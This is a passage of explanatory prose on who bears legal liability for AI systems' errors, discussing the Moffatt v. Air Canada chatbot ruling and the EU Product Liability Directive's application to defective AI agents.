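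A business that uses an AI system to deal with the public may be held responsible for what the system tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it fits Bryson's view that responsibility should stay with the people behind the machine.

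A user who pays for his AI agent's mistake may want to recover the money from the agent's provider. Their contract may limit such claims, and the fiduciary duties that some writers propose for providers are not yet a reliable basis for a claim. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if a defect causes injury, damages property or destroys personal data, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses. Under the directive, a user could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that a defective AI agent erased, but not the price of a roof rack that the agent bought and that didn't fit.
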